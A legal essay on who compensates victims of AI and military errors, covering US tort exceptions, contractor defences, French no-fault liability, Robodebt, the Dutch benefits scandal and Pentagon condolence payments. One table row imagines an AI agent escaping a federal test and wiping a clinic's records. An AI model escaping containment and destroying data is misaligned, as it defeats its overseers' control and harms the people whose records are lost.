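A claimant often has to overcome the Act's exceptions before trying to prove negligence. Courts normally consider these exceptions early, before the claimant can demand the government's records.

The discretionary function exception protects choices that involve judgment about public policy, even if the official abused their discretion. Choosing a targeting system, accepting its error rate or leaving a test network open to the internet would probably qualify. The exception does not apply if a regulation or internal order prescribed a specific step and an employee skipped it. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the exception applied in Nelms's case, although the trial judge had dismissed the claim on that ground.

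In 2017 an FBI team looking for a gang member broke into the wrong house in Atlanta and held a family at gunpoint. The lead agent said his GPS device had sent him there, but he had since thrown it away. In *Martin v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court revived the family's suit and told the appeals court to reconsider whether the discretionary function exception, which bars suits over policy judgments, applied. If an agent's use of a GPS device counts as a policy judgment, almost any police use of AI would seem to count as well.

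The foreign country exception excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the exception depends on where the victim suffered the injury. It would therefore cover claims over the children killed at the Minab school in Iran, even though the people who failed to update the school's record may well have been in the United States.

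| Malfunction | Where the claim would probably stop |
|---|---|
| Targeting software recommends a school abroad | Foreign country exception, and combatant activities exception |
| An agent escapes from a federal test and wipes a clinic's records in Ohio | Discretionary function exception, unless staff broke a binding rule |
| A government chatbot gives a citizen false advice | Exception for misrepresentation |
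| A carefully tested military drone crashes into a house in Ohio | No negligence |
| Face-matching software leads federal agents to arrest the wrong person | May go ahead, because a 1974 amendment allows claims for false arrest by federal law-enforcement officers |

The combatant activities exception excludes claims arising from the armed forces' combatant activities "during time of war". In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of the people killed on the Iranian airliner in 1988 sued both the government and the companies that had built Aegis, the American warship's computerised air defence system. The Ninth Circuit said that it could hear a claim for damages arising from war, even from enemy civilians, but that Congress had not consented to this suit. The exception applied even though war had not been declared, and it made no difference whether the missiles were "smart" or dumb, or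 whether the attack resulted from miscalculation.

The judges gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this result. Soldiers should not have to worry about lawsuits in battle. War has countless innocent victims, and it would make little sense to compensate only the few whom the armed forces hurt through negligence. Few Americans would want to punish their servicemen for harming enemy civilians while defending themselves.

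These reasons apply much better to a captain with minutes to decide than to software that engineers trained in peacetime, or to a list of fixed targets that staff reviewed before the war. The argument about punishment is also weak when the Treasury would be paying. But the court's wording leaves little room for such distinctions. It counted tracking and identifying an aircraft as combat, and a recommendation from a decision-support system such as Maven would very likely count too.

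An accident at sea might be different. Bloomberg Government's *Family of Military Boat Strike Victims Sue Over Deaths* reports that in January 2026 relatives of men killed in an American strike on a boat sued under two older statutes. That strike was deliberate, but the case could affect accidental ones. Neither statute waives immunity, so the families need a waiver from elsewhere. The *Koohi* court read the combat exception into one maritime waiver, but it was describing hostilities with "the military forces of another nation", which does not fit suspected smugglers.

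### Suing the manufacturer

Victims who cannot sue the government may try the company that built the system. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court created a defence for contractors with three conditions:

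1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers they entailed.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) described the immunity of the armed forces and their suppliers as "an almost insurmountable hurdle" for victims of autonomous weapons. Suppliers' immunity has since narrowed. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan killed five people with a bomb he had built on the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, sued Fluor, the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber. The lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combat, but the U.S. Supreme Court let it proceed by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The majority reasoned that a contractor shares the government's protection only for conduct that the government directed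 or authorised. The Army had found that Fluor broke its instructions.

The majority repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies how much it must cool, but not how to build it. The government's silence about a safety feature does not protect the manufacturer. Contracts for trained models probably resemble the air conditioner contract, because an agency can specify an accuracy rate but can't specify what the model learns. Manufacturers of stock products generally get no protection either, which matters when armed forces buy commercial models.

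A supplier could reply that the government knew and accepted the error rate, so any error within that rate resulted from the government's own decision. That argument is strong if the supplier disclosed the rate honestly and the errors were of the kind it had described. It is weaker if the supplier knew that the model failed far more often in some cases, such as schools that had once been barracks.

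To sue Palantir over Minab, the families would have to identify a duty that it breached, and Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data. They would also face *Koohi*, in which the court dismissed the claim against the makers of Aegis because nobody owed a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom the Navy directed force. *Hencely* casts some doubt on how far that protection extends but did not overrule *Koohi*.

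Three justices dissented because a trial could expose secret documents and require commanders to testify. Contractors are likely to rethink their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Congress could still protect AI suppliers. The majority noted that Congress had expressly protected companies that carried out atomic weapons tests.

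### French liability without fault

France has separate courts for claims against the state, with the Conseil d'État at the top, and these courts have developed their own rules. Fault is the ordinary basis of liability, but it became the general rule only in 1905. Nineteenth-century judges held that the sovereign could do no wrong, so they could not find the state at fault. As the French textbook chapter *Section III* (2020) explains, they could still make the state pay without fault, and they did so early in that century when public works damaged private property.

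Liability for risk began with *Cames*, which the Conseil d'État decided in 1895. In July 1892 a power hammer at the state arsenal in Tarbes threw off a shard of metal that injured a workman named Cames, who lost the use of his left hand. Nobody had been careless, but the court ordered the state to pay him an annual sum.

The court later extended the idea to neighbours. During the First World War the army stored large quantities of grenades in a fort beside a built-up area and handled them constantly to supply the front. The fort blew up in March 1916. In *Regnault-Desroziers* (1919), the Conseil d'État held the state liable "independently of any fault", because the operations created risks beyond those that neighbours normally have to bear. The government commissioner, the independent lawyer who advises the court, had found definite carelessness and recommended an ordinary fault ruling. *Conditions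 et limites de la responsabilité pour risque* (2014), a commentary on the case, calls the court's choice of risk as the basis for liability rather gratuitous. But it helped later claimants, who no longer had to investigate how an army ran its stores. In 1949 the court took a similar approach to bystanders hit by police gunfire.

In France, the state can also owe compensation for lawful decisions. Basilio Couitéas had a court order to remove people from his estate in Tunisia, but the French government refused to send troops because it feared serious unrest. In *Basilio Couitéas* (1923), the Conseil d'État accepted that the refusal was lawful but still awarded him compensation, because he had suffered a total and lasting loss for the public's benefit. The principle, known as equality before public burdens, is that everyone should share the cost when a policy helps everyone but ruins one person.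 The harm has to be "special and abnormal", according to a University of Texas School of Law summary of the cases, and people who knew that the decision might go against them cannot claim.

The jurist Léon Duguit saw state liability as a kind of social insurance. *State Liability*, an English-language chapter on the French rules, explains an objection by the British scholar Carol Harlow, who argues that courts should deal with liability and leave compensation to legislation or voluntary payments. Her objection has some force for AI, because judges can easily compensate one landowner but are badly placed to design a scheme for thousands of people whom a model has each harmed slightly.

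In peacetime the French rules would help many victims of AI accidents. If an experimental armed drone crashed into a village near its test range, the villagers would have a good claim even if the army had made no mistakes in testing it. The equality principle might help someone whose business collapsed because software had lawfully closed the only road to it. It would help less if an error affected much of the population, because a burden that many people share is not special.

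This liability does not normally extend to combat. In 1999 French aircraft took part in NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which blocked shipping on the Danube for years. Two French companies whose boats could not move claimed more than €9.8 million. In *Société Touax* (2010), the Conseil d'État held that military operations by their nature cannot make the state liable, even under the equality principle, unless legislation expressly provides for it. According to the textbook, the French state remains immune in only two areas: military operations and acts of government, which are mostly matters of diplomacy.

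The *Regnault-Desroziers* ruling had already confined its rule to accidents "outside any act of war". Liability therefore depends on whether the harm arose from a military operation, not on the weapon or the date. The neighbours won compensation even though the grenades exploded in wartime. If the same experimental drone killed a family during a French operation abroad, their relatives would have no claim under the judge-made rules.

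### Germany and the Kunduz airstrike

German law makes the state liable when an official culpably breaches a duty owed to the person harmed. The leading case about war concerns a mistaken identification that did not involve AI. On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, a German commander in northern Afghanistan, called in American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked and that were stuck in the Kunduz river. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them villagers who had come to collect fuel. Germany made voluntary payments to families. A father who had lost two sons and a widow with six children also sued, for €40,000 and €50,000 respectively.

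The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed their claims on 6 October 2016. It held that international law gave the families no claim of their own, because such claims belong to the victim's state. It also held that the German law on official liability does not cover harm that German forces do to foreigners in combat abroad. The judges reasoned that the legislators who wrote that law did not have such operations in mind, and that parliament should decide whether to extend it because doing so would affect the budget and Germany's alliances.

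The judges added that the families would have lost anyway, because Klein had not culpably breached a duty. He had used the sources available to him, and an informant had repeatedly assured him by telephone that only insurgents were at the tankers, so he had no reason to expect civilians there.

In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the case on this second ground. It also doubted that a blanket exclusion of combat abroad was compatible with the constitution's protection of fundamental rights, so the exclusion could be overturned. Even then, relatives of people killed through an error in targeting software would still have to prove fault, and an officer who had checked the software's recommendation against every other available source would probably have a good defence.

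### Automated decisions about benefits

Governments have paid far more for errors in automated administration than for mistaken attacks. The two largest cases, in Australia and the Netherlands, involved decisions about welfare payments.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015 and ran at full scale from 2016. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax office records. The tax office had annual totals, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the system divided the year's total by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and then claimed benefits. The system would record income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, even those without work, and would flag the person as having cheated. People then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

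The law did not allow the government to establish debts by averaging alone. The government conceded this in a test case in November 2019, and in May 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million. A class action settled in November 2020 for a further A$112 million, including legal costs. That was less than A$300 each for roughly 400,000 people, not much more than interest on the money the government had wrongly taken.

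The refunds did not depend on anyone's state of mind, because a government has to return money it collected without legal authority, even if the mistake was honest. This rule works much like strict liability, but it did not extend to compensation for distress and other consequences. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy saw more evidence of a huge blunder than of officials knowingly breaking the law.

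In 2023 a royal commission reported that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, and that the cabinet had been given a misleading account. The claimants returned to court alleging misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2025, nine years after the scheme reached full scale, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That is more than four times the earlier settlement, which was agreed when the affair still looked like a mistake.

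In the Netherlands the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Under its reading of the law, a small error, such as failing to pay a modest share of the nursery's fees, could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. From 2013 the authority also used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications its staff should check. The model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

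A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the next month. By then the government had promised every wronged parent a flat €30,000. Parents had to show that they were victims, but not how much they had lost, and those with larger losses could apply for more. The authority eventually recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and the scheme has cost billions of euros.

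This was also more than a mistake. In 2017 one of the tax authority's own lawyers told her superiors that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but they did not act on her advice. Prosecutors nevertheless declined to open a criminal investigation. Families who lost their benefits in 2014 waited more than six years for the flat payment, and many waited longer for a full assessment of their losses.

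Robodebt used arithmetic, and much of the harm in the Dutch case came from a harsh rule that people applied after the model had selected a family. An AI system could do similar damage, but the people it harmed would lack some of what helped these claimants. Robodebt had a single legal flaw that undermined every debt based on averaging, so one test case could settle the principle for hundreds of thousands of people. A model that wrongly flags 2 per cent of claimants, each for a different reason, has no single flaw common to every case, so everyone affected might have to contest their own decision, often for too little money to justify a lawyer.

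The reason for an error would also be harder to find. Anyone with payslips could show that the Australian calculation was wrong, whereas Dutch officials checking a high-risk application did not know why the model had chosen it. European product liability law will soon ease this problem for people who sue software manufacturers, but it does not treat a benefits agency as a manufacturer. French law addresses the problem more directly by treating an unlawful administrative decision as a fault in itself. A family in France whose benefits were stopped unlawfully would not have to explain how the software went wrong, although it would still have to prove its loss.

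Proof that officials knew the whole scheme was illegal, which made the second Australian claim so valuable, would also be rarer. An agency that has measured its model's error rate knows that some decisions will be wrong, but this does not mean it knows the scheme is illegal. The Dutch flat payment does not depend on what officials knew, so it would suit AI errors well, provided that the agency keeps a record of whom its software flagged.

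## Voluntary payments to civilians harmed in war

Courts reject most claims that arise from combat, so a family that loses relatives in a mistaken air strike can usually hope only for a voluntary, or ex gratia, payment. *An Examination of U.S. Military Payments to Civilians Harmed During Conflict* (Gluck, 2020) traces the American practice back to the Korean War. Only some victims have ever received these payments, and the United States has made very few since 2020.

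### The legal basis for American payments

Congress passed the Foreign Claims Act in 1942 to deal with harm that American forces cause abroad outside combat. Commissions of one or more officers settle the claims and can pay up to $100,000, according to the text on the US government's GovInfo site. If an army truck knocks down a farmer's wall, the farmer files a claim and a commission works out the cost. If the damage comes from a military activity such as a training exercise, the farmer does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

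The Act does not cover harm that results directly or indirectly from combat. This "combat exclusion" has one exception, for an accident or malfunction of a military aircraft or its weapons while the aircraft is preparing for, flying to or returning from a mission. A homeowner may therefore have a claim if a software fault causes a drone flying home to drop a bomb on the house, but has none if targeting software recommends the house as a target and an officer approves the strike.

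Solatia are small payments made to express sympathy where this is customary, such as in South Korea. If a soldier's car kills a pedestrian there, the unit can send money to the family within days, whatever happens to the formal claim. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders also made condolence payments, mostly from a fund for small relief and reconstruction projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted about $1.9 million in solatia and more than $29 million in condolence payments in the two countries between 2003 and 2006. The usual ceiling was $2,500 for a death.

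Section 1213 of the defence authorisation act for 2020 replaced the condolence payments from that fund with a separate authority to pay up to $3 million a year, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*. The Pentagon can now make ex gratia payments for harm caused by American force only under this authority. It was originally due to expire at the end of 2022, as the Nuhanovic Foundation's *US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2023) notes, but Congress has since extended it.

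### From a report to an offer

Two Pentagon documents set out the procedure. The first is the Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians*, which date from June 2020. The second is the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), published under the name the department adopted in 2025. A case that ends in payment goes through four steps:

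1. **Report.** Troops, journalists, aid groups or relatives report that civilians have come to harm. Staff at the regional command check the date and place against American operations, and can close the case if nothing matches.
2. **Assessment.** A unit that took no part in the strike gathers evidence, such as surveillance footage, intelligence, social media posts and sometimes interviews.
3. **Finding.** The command decides whether American operations more likely than not killed or injured civilians.
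4. **Offer.** A commander may then offer money, but does not have to.

Before making an offer, the commander must get legal advice and confirm that American forces, or partners fighting alongside them, caused the harm. The commander must also try in good faith to establish that the recipient is "friendly to the United States". The commander should normally make the offer within 90 days of the incident, because condolences mean less as time passes.

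An authorised commander can approve up to $5,000 for each person who was killed or injured or who lost property. A more senior officer, such as the head of a joint task force, can approve up to $15,000 if the head of the regional command has delegated that power. The head of the regional command, or that officer's designee, must approve anything higher. The regulations set no maximum per person, but the whole programme has an annual limit. If cash would offend local custom, the commander can instead offer a gift worth up to $415.

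A payment under these rules is not an admission of legal responsibility. It is also not compensation for the loss, because the regulations forbid commanders to use the money to restore people to their previous position. Families have no right to a payment, and the regulations give them no way to appeal against a refusal or a low offer. Commanders must record the facts and the amount when they approve an offer, but they do not have to record their reasons for deciding against one or explain them to the family.

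The 2020 regulations were meant to last until February 2022. Congress amended section 1213 in December 2021, and the Pentagon wrote in its reports for 2022 and 2023 that it had begun updating the regulations to match. Its August 2026 report still refers commanders to the 2020 version.

### How much the Pentagon has paid

Between 2015 and 2019 the Pentagon made 1,580 payments worth just under $4.9 million, and all but six went to Afghans. The number of payments rose from 40 in 2015 to 611 in 2019, and their yearly total rose from $207,056 to $1,544,125. The average payment fell from $5,176 to $2,527. For comparison, Gluck puts Afghanistan's 2018 minimum wage at about $83 a month.

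Less than half of this money went to civilians whom American forces had injured or bereaved. Some of it paid for damaged property, and some went to relatives of Afghans who had died fighting on the American side. The Pentagon called the payments to these relatives "hero payments" and made 290 of them in 2018. The Intercept reported in 2020 that only 71 of the 611 payments in 2019 were condolence payments for death or injury, ranging from $169 to $35,000. The Pentagon counted 132 civilians killed by American operations in 2019.

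Then the payments nearly stopped. The Pentagon made none in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, according to Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* (2024). In 2023 it made two, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2024). The withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 explains part of the fall, since almost all the earlier recipients lived there, but not why people with old claims elsewhere got nothing. The American-led coalition had acknowledged killing 1,410 civilians in the war against Islamic State, and Congress had made $15 million available for payments by 2024.

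The latest reports give no yearly total. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), which covers 2024, mentions two cases in which officials were still considering payment. In one, a man died in an air strike in Iraq. In the other, one child died and two were hurt at an American weapons range in Syria. In a third case, from 2023, an aid group contacted two bereaved Iraqi families on the military's behalf to offer money, and both families asked not to be contacted again.

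In its report on 2025, the department accepts that three air strikes in Yemen that April killed 153 civilians and injured 243. In each case it decided, without giving a reason, that an ex gratia payment was not appropriate. It had not interviewed witnesses or visited the sites, because the area was contested. Of the three strikes, it recorded the one near Saada least carefully. According to The Intercept, that strike hit a detention centre for migrants. The report's table gives 68 dead and 47 injured, while its text gives 47 dead and 68 injured. Only the table's figures fit the report's total.

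### Five accidents compared

States have sometimes paid far more than these rules envisage. The differences between five well-known accidents are enormous:

| Accident | Payment for the dead and injured | Time from accident to payment or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, shot down by an American warship, 1988 | $61.8 million for 248 Iranians, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim | Seven and a half years |
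| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, bombed by an American aircraft, 1999 | $4.5 million for three dead and 27 injured | Twelve weeks |
| Fuel tankers near Kunduz, bombed on a German officer's order, 2009 | $5,000 to each of roughly 90 families | Eleven months |
| Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, attacked by an American aircraft, 2015 | $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury | About six months |
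| Drone strike in Kabul, 2021 | An offer, with no amount made public | Seven weeks for the offer |

The amounts bear little relation to how badly the attackers behaved. Forty-two people died at the Kunduz hospital, President Obama apologised, and the military's own inquiry found that its personnel had broken the law of war. The United States never accepted that shooting down the Iranian airliner was unlawful, yet it paid fifty times as much for each wage earner killed on board as it paid for each death at Kunduz. Local incomes, which the 2020 regulations tell commanders to consider, explain only part of the gap, because Iranians in the 1990s did not earn fifty times as much as Afghans in 2015.

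Unlike Afghanistan, Iran could in practice take the United States to court. It sued over the airliner at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and a 1996 settlement of $131.8 million ended that case along with some unrelated banking claims. The United States called its payment to the families ex gratia, but it paid under the threat of a judgment, and a large part of the price was for ending the lawsuit.

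China had other ways to put pressure on the United States. It had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, was negotiating with Washington over entry to the World Trade Organization, and suspended military contacts after the bombing. Crowds in several Chinese cities had also attacked American diplomatic buildings. The two governments first agreed on payments for the victims. In December 1999 the United States promised a further $28 million for damage to the embassy, and China promised $2.87 million for damage to the American buildings.

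Afghanistan's government depended on American and German troops and money to survive. It protested about civilian deaths, often angrily, but it had no lawsuit it could offer to withdraw and could not easily threaten its protectors. By the time of the Kabul strike, the Taliban had taken over, and no Afghan government that Washington recognised was left to press the claim. The strike killed ten members of one extended family, including seven children. The Pentagon promised condolence payments and help with moving to the United States. A year later the family was still waiting for the money.

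The embassy bombing is the most similar of the five to the strike on the school in Minab. American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away, but they located it with outdated maps and checked the target against databases that still listed the embassy at an old address. Within about six weeks, a senior American diplomat went to Beijing to explain the mistake.

At the rates used for Iran Air, compensation for the 156 deaths counted by the Minab prosecutor would total about $28.8 million before adjusting for inflation, if all 36 adults counted as wage earners. At the rate used for the Kunduz hospital, it would total $936,000. The larger sum is nearly ten times the Pentagon's annual limit for ex gratia payments, so the money would have to come from elsewhere in the budget, as it did for the settlements with Iran and China.

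Since 1996, Iran has lost one means of putting pressure on the United States. It had relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty that allowed either country to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. The United States ended that treaty after the Court ruled against it in a sanctions case in 2018, and Iran has no obvious other basis for bringing a claim about bombing.

### For and against the practice

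The main advantage of ex gratia payments is that a family does not have to prove fault. The military has to accept that its forces probably caused the harm, but nobody has to decide whether the commander was careless. If an algorithm mistook a family's house for a barracks, the family would not need to know that software was involved. These payments come closer to strict liability than any other law or practice that applies to combat, though only when a commander chooses to pay.

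Voluntary payment can also be fast. The families from the Kunduz hospital received offers within months, whereas the two Afghans who sued Germany over the tankers lost in its highest civil court seven years after the bombing. A commander who can pay without admitting anything does not have to wait for lawyers to agree on whether the strike was legal. The 2020 regulations do not require recipients to waive their claims, although few have claims that a court would hear.

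Just Security's article, written by people who work for groups that represent survivors, reports that some families would value even a modest payment as a symbol, while others would apply just for an apology or an explanation of the strike. Two Iraqi families asked for payment in June 2022 over a strike in Mosul six years earlier, in which the military had already acknowledged harming civilians. One of the victims, Hassan Aleiwi Muhammad Sultan, was ten when shrapnel left him partly paralysed. Nearly two years after applying, the families had received no decision.

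Such silence is common. An American air strike in Somalia in April 2018 killed a woman named Luul and a child. The military later acknowledged both deaths, and in 2025 it concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The Intercept reported in 2024 that Luul's family had tried for more than five years to reach the US government, including through its online reporting portal, and had never received a reply. A family that gets no reply cannot tell whether officials have rejected its request, are still considering it or have never read it.

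The purpose of the payments is a deeper problem than their administration. Under the regulations, they mainly aim to keep the support of people among whom American troops operate. InterAction's *Making Amends for Civilian Harm* objects that this puts American interests before victims' needs. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International made a related point about Mosul and Raqqa, which American aircraft bombed heavily while few American ground troops were there. Commanders had little reason to seek residents' goodwill, so most residents had little chance of being offered anything.

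An army that uses AI to pick targets and hits them from hundreds of kilometres away has almost no daily contact with the people living near them, and therefore no military reason to pay when it makes a mistake. The regulations state that payments may be rare in conventional combat and more frequent in counterinsurgency. They forbid offers to residents of a country or locality whose population as a whole is at war with the United States, and offers of money that a hostile armed group would probably seize or tax. Gluck notes that the last rule seems to exclude people who live under such a group against their will.

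Refusing to admit anything also makes it harder for a government to show remorse. It has to make clear that the money it hands over is not compensation, and the regulations warn commanders that this may offend some recipients. The two Iraqi families who wanted no further contact may have been offended, though the Pentagon did not publicly record their reasons.

### Payments and later violence

If payments are meant to win over local people, their effect should be measurable. There is good evidence of the problem they are meant to solve. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and colleagues, 2010) compared Afghan districts over time, using the military's own records for 2009 and early 2010. The average incident in which international forces harmed civilians caused two casualties, and in an average district it led to about six more clashes with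 insurgents over the next six weeks.

The strongest study of the effects of helping victims is Jason Lyall's *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars* (2019). It examines an American aid programme that investigated 1,061 incidents in Afghanistan between 2011 and 2013 in which either side had harmed civilians. Victims of 592 incidents received help, such as food, household goods, medical care or job training, and the others did not. Lyall argues that the help was distributed almost at random, because it depended on administrative accidents rather than on how violent the area was. Insurgents attacked international forces about 23 per cent less often around the places that had received aid, for up to two years. Attacks on Afghan forces and on civilians did not clearly change.

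This was not a true experiment, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), a civilian agency, provided the help in kind and through local staff. Cash from the military that caused the harm might work differently. Daniel Silverman's *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020) examines records of condolence payments by American forces in Iraq from 2004 to 2008. Where troops paid, harm to civilians led to fewer insurgent attacks than it otherwise would have. But commanders chose when to pay, and they may have paid more readily in places that were already becoming safer. Silverman's statistical controls reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

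Both studies point the same way, and I find them persuasive for wars in which troops live among the population. But they give an army no reason to compensate people in a country where it has no troops for insurgents to attack, as was the case for the United States in Yemen in 2025. The aid programme in Lyall's study was also much larger than the Pentagon's payments. In fiscal year 2019, Congress gave the Afghan programme $10 million and a similar one in Iraq $7.5 million. The US government closed USAID in 2025, so any future scheme would need another agency to run it.

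### A rejected claim and an early use of Maven

One rejected claim has turned out to involve AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars with The Intercept, describes the case of Barakat, a Syrian farm worker aged 35. One night in October 2019, two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press while American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, about 300 metres away. Project Maven, which then used AI to find people and vehicles in surveillance footage, detected the friends' vehicle, which the human observers had missed. The commander on the ground called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

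The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed a civilian. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

On the published facts, the software may not have malfunctioned, since it found a vehicle that was there. The mistake was the judgment that the men inside were a threat, and it is unclear whether the software's output encouraged that judgment. Whether the software was at fault made no difference to Barakat, because his case failed at the third step, the finding. The military can make a payment under section 1213 only if it first accepts that it harmed civilians. The organisation that fired therefore decides whether the victim was a civilian, and the victim cannot challenge the decision.

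### The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff

Far fewer people are now available to carry out this procedure. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm, and a December 2023 instruction made it into standing rules. These require every regional command to maintain a team that assesses reports of harm, and they allow payments long after the event. The instruction formally remains in force, and the Pentagon changed no major policy in this field in 2024. But its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence lost most of its staff in 2025, and the Associated Press reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the office.

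Central Command still had 15 reports from Yemen to assess in February 2026, the month the war with Iran began. One official told The Intercept that the backlog "doesn't bode well for the war in Iran". Fewer assessors make fewer findings, and civilians are offered payment only after a finding.

### Has anyone paid the Minab families?

By early December 2026 there was no public report that the United States had paid any of the Minab families or offered them money. In April, five former American officials criticised the Pentagon's silence in a BBC report, which Dawn summarised in *Former US officials criticise Pentagon's silence on deadly school attack* (2026). One of them, the retired military lawyer Rachel VanLandingham, thought the silence was a striking departure from the usual response. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted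 blame.

Amnesty International USA (2026) called in June for reparations to the families. Iran's mission in Geneva demanded compensation about five months after the strike, according to News Central TV's *Iran Demands Reparations Over Minab School Attack*. Relatives and survivors have also gone to court in Tehran, where they testified at a first civil hearing, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. An Iranian court may well award them damages, but the United States does not pay Iranian judgments.

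Even a sympathetic American commander would have trouble making an offer under section 1213. Central Command has not published a finding that it harmed civilians at the school. Even if it published one, the rule against paying residents of a country at war with the United States would probably exclude the families, at least until the conflict is clearly over. Officials might also argue that the Iranian state would take the money. Payment would therefore require a political decision by the president or Congress, probably as part of a wider settlement with Iran. The relatives of the Iran Air passengers waited seven and a half years for such a settlement.

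## Proposals for no-fault state liability in war

Since the 1990s, a few international lawyers have argued that states should have a duty to compensate civilians they harm in war, even when their forces broke no rule. No treaty contains such a duty. The proposals differ mainly in which harms would trigger payment, so a family that lost its home to a targeting error could be compensated under one proposal but not under another.

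### Payment for lawful attacks

The law of war accepts that even careful armies will kill some civilians. Ronen's 2009 article *Avoid or compensate?* explains that an army could obey a ban on all such deaths only by never attacking. The law therefore requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but "feasible" cannot be read literally, because it is always feasible not to attack. If the attackers took enough care and did not expect excessive harm, the deaths count as unavoidable and nobody owes the families compensation.

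Ronen examines a duty to compensate those families, which she calls "quasi-strict" liability. The attacking side would owe them money even if it was not at fault, but the attack would remain lawful. Both sides in a war would be liable, since both carry out attacks. She compares claims by individuals, claims by their governments and a mixture of the two. She calls the duty "morally laudable" but expects it to disturb the balance that the law of war strikes between military and civilian interests, and concludes that it would need fine-tuning.

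One possible adjustment is to impose the duty to compensate only on a state that resorted to force unlawfully, which is how Abraham (2019), in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs*, reads Ronen. A country defending itself against an invasion would then owe nothing for its lawful attacks, while the invader would pay for all the civilian harm it caused.

Michael Reisman, a professor at Yale Law School, made a broader claim in 1997, the year after Israeli shells killed more than 100 civilians sheltering at a UN compound in Qana, Lebanon. He argued that calling harm "collateral damage" may protect a state from criminal responsibility but should not release it from "a civil obligation to compensate, directly and promptly". *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (Reisman 2013) returns to the subject, with particular concern for wars that a state chooses to fight.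 Abraham explains that Reisman's reasoning resembles the French principle of equality before public burdens, since taxpayers would share a cost that would otherwise fall on whoever happened to live near the target.

### A rule for autonomous weapons

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof imagines soldiers deploying an autonomous weapon to protect their own forces. The weapon enters a remote village and kills everyone there. If nobody intended this or acted recklessly, nobody has committed a war crime, because war crimes require wilful conduct.

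Crootof proposes a civil counterpart to the war crime, called a war tort. It would be a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which the state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty. The same act could be both a war crime and a war tort. For ordinary weapons, Crootof thinks a negligence standard may be appropriate. For autonomous weapons she wants strict liability, so the state that fields the weapon would pay no matter how carefully it had tested the weapon. The state would have one defence, proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. That might apply to a smuggler who sailed into a minefield he knew about, but not to villagers asleep in their homes.

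Crootof would prefer to put this rule in a treaty, perhaps with its own tribunal. The International Court of Justice is a poor forum because it can hear a case only if both states have consented. When she wrote, 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. She also doubts that governments or families would reliably bring claims, since governments drop good claims for political reasons and few families can afford to sue a foreign state. She therefore suggests independent officials, called International Representative Plaintiffs, who would bring cases on behalf of victims and, like prosecutors, decide which ones to pursue.

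Crootof's proposal may not cover the accidents for which she designed it. A war tort requires a serious violation of IHL, but most of the rules on attack are duties of care. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, no war tort occurs when a well-tested weapon misidentifies a house as a command post, and strict liability does not apply. Crootof seems to assume that a massacre by a machine is a violation whatever the humans did. Abraham reads Crootof's strict rule as covering any loss the weapon causes, even without a violation. A treaty would have to adopt that broader version expressly to be sure of covering such accidents.

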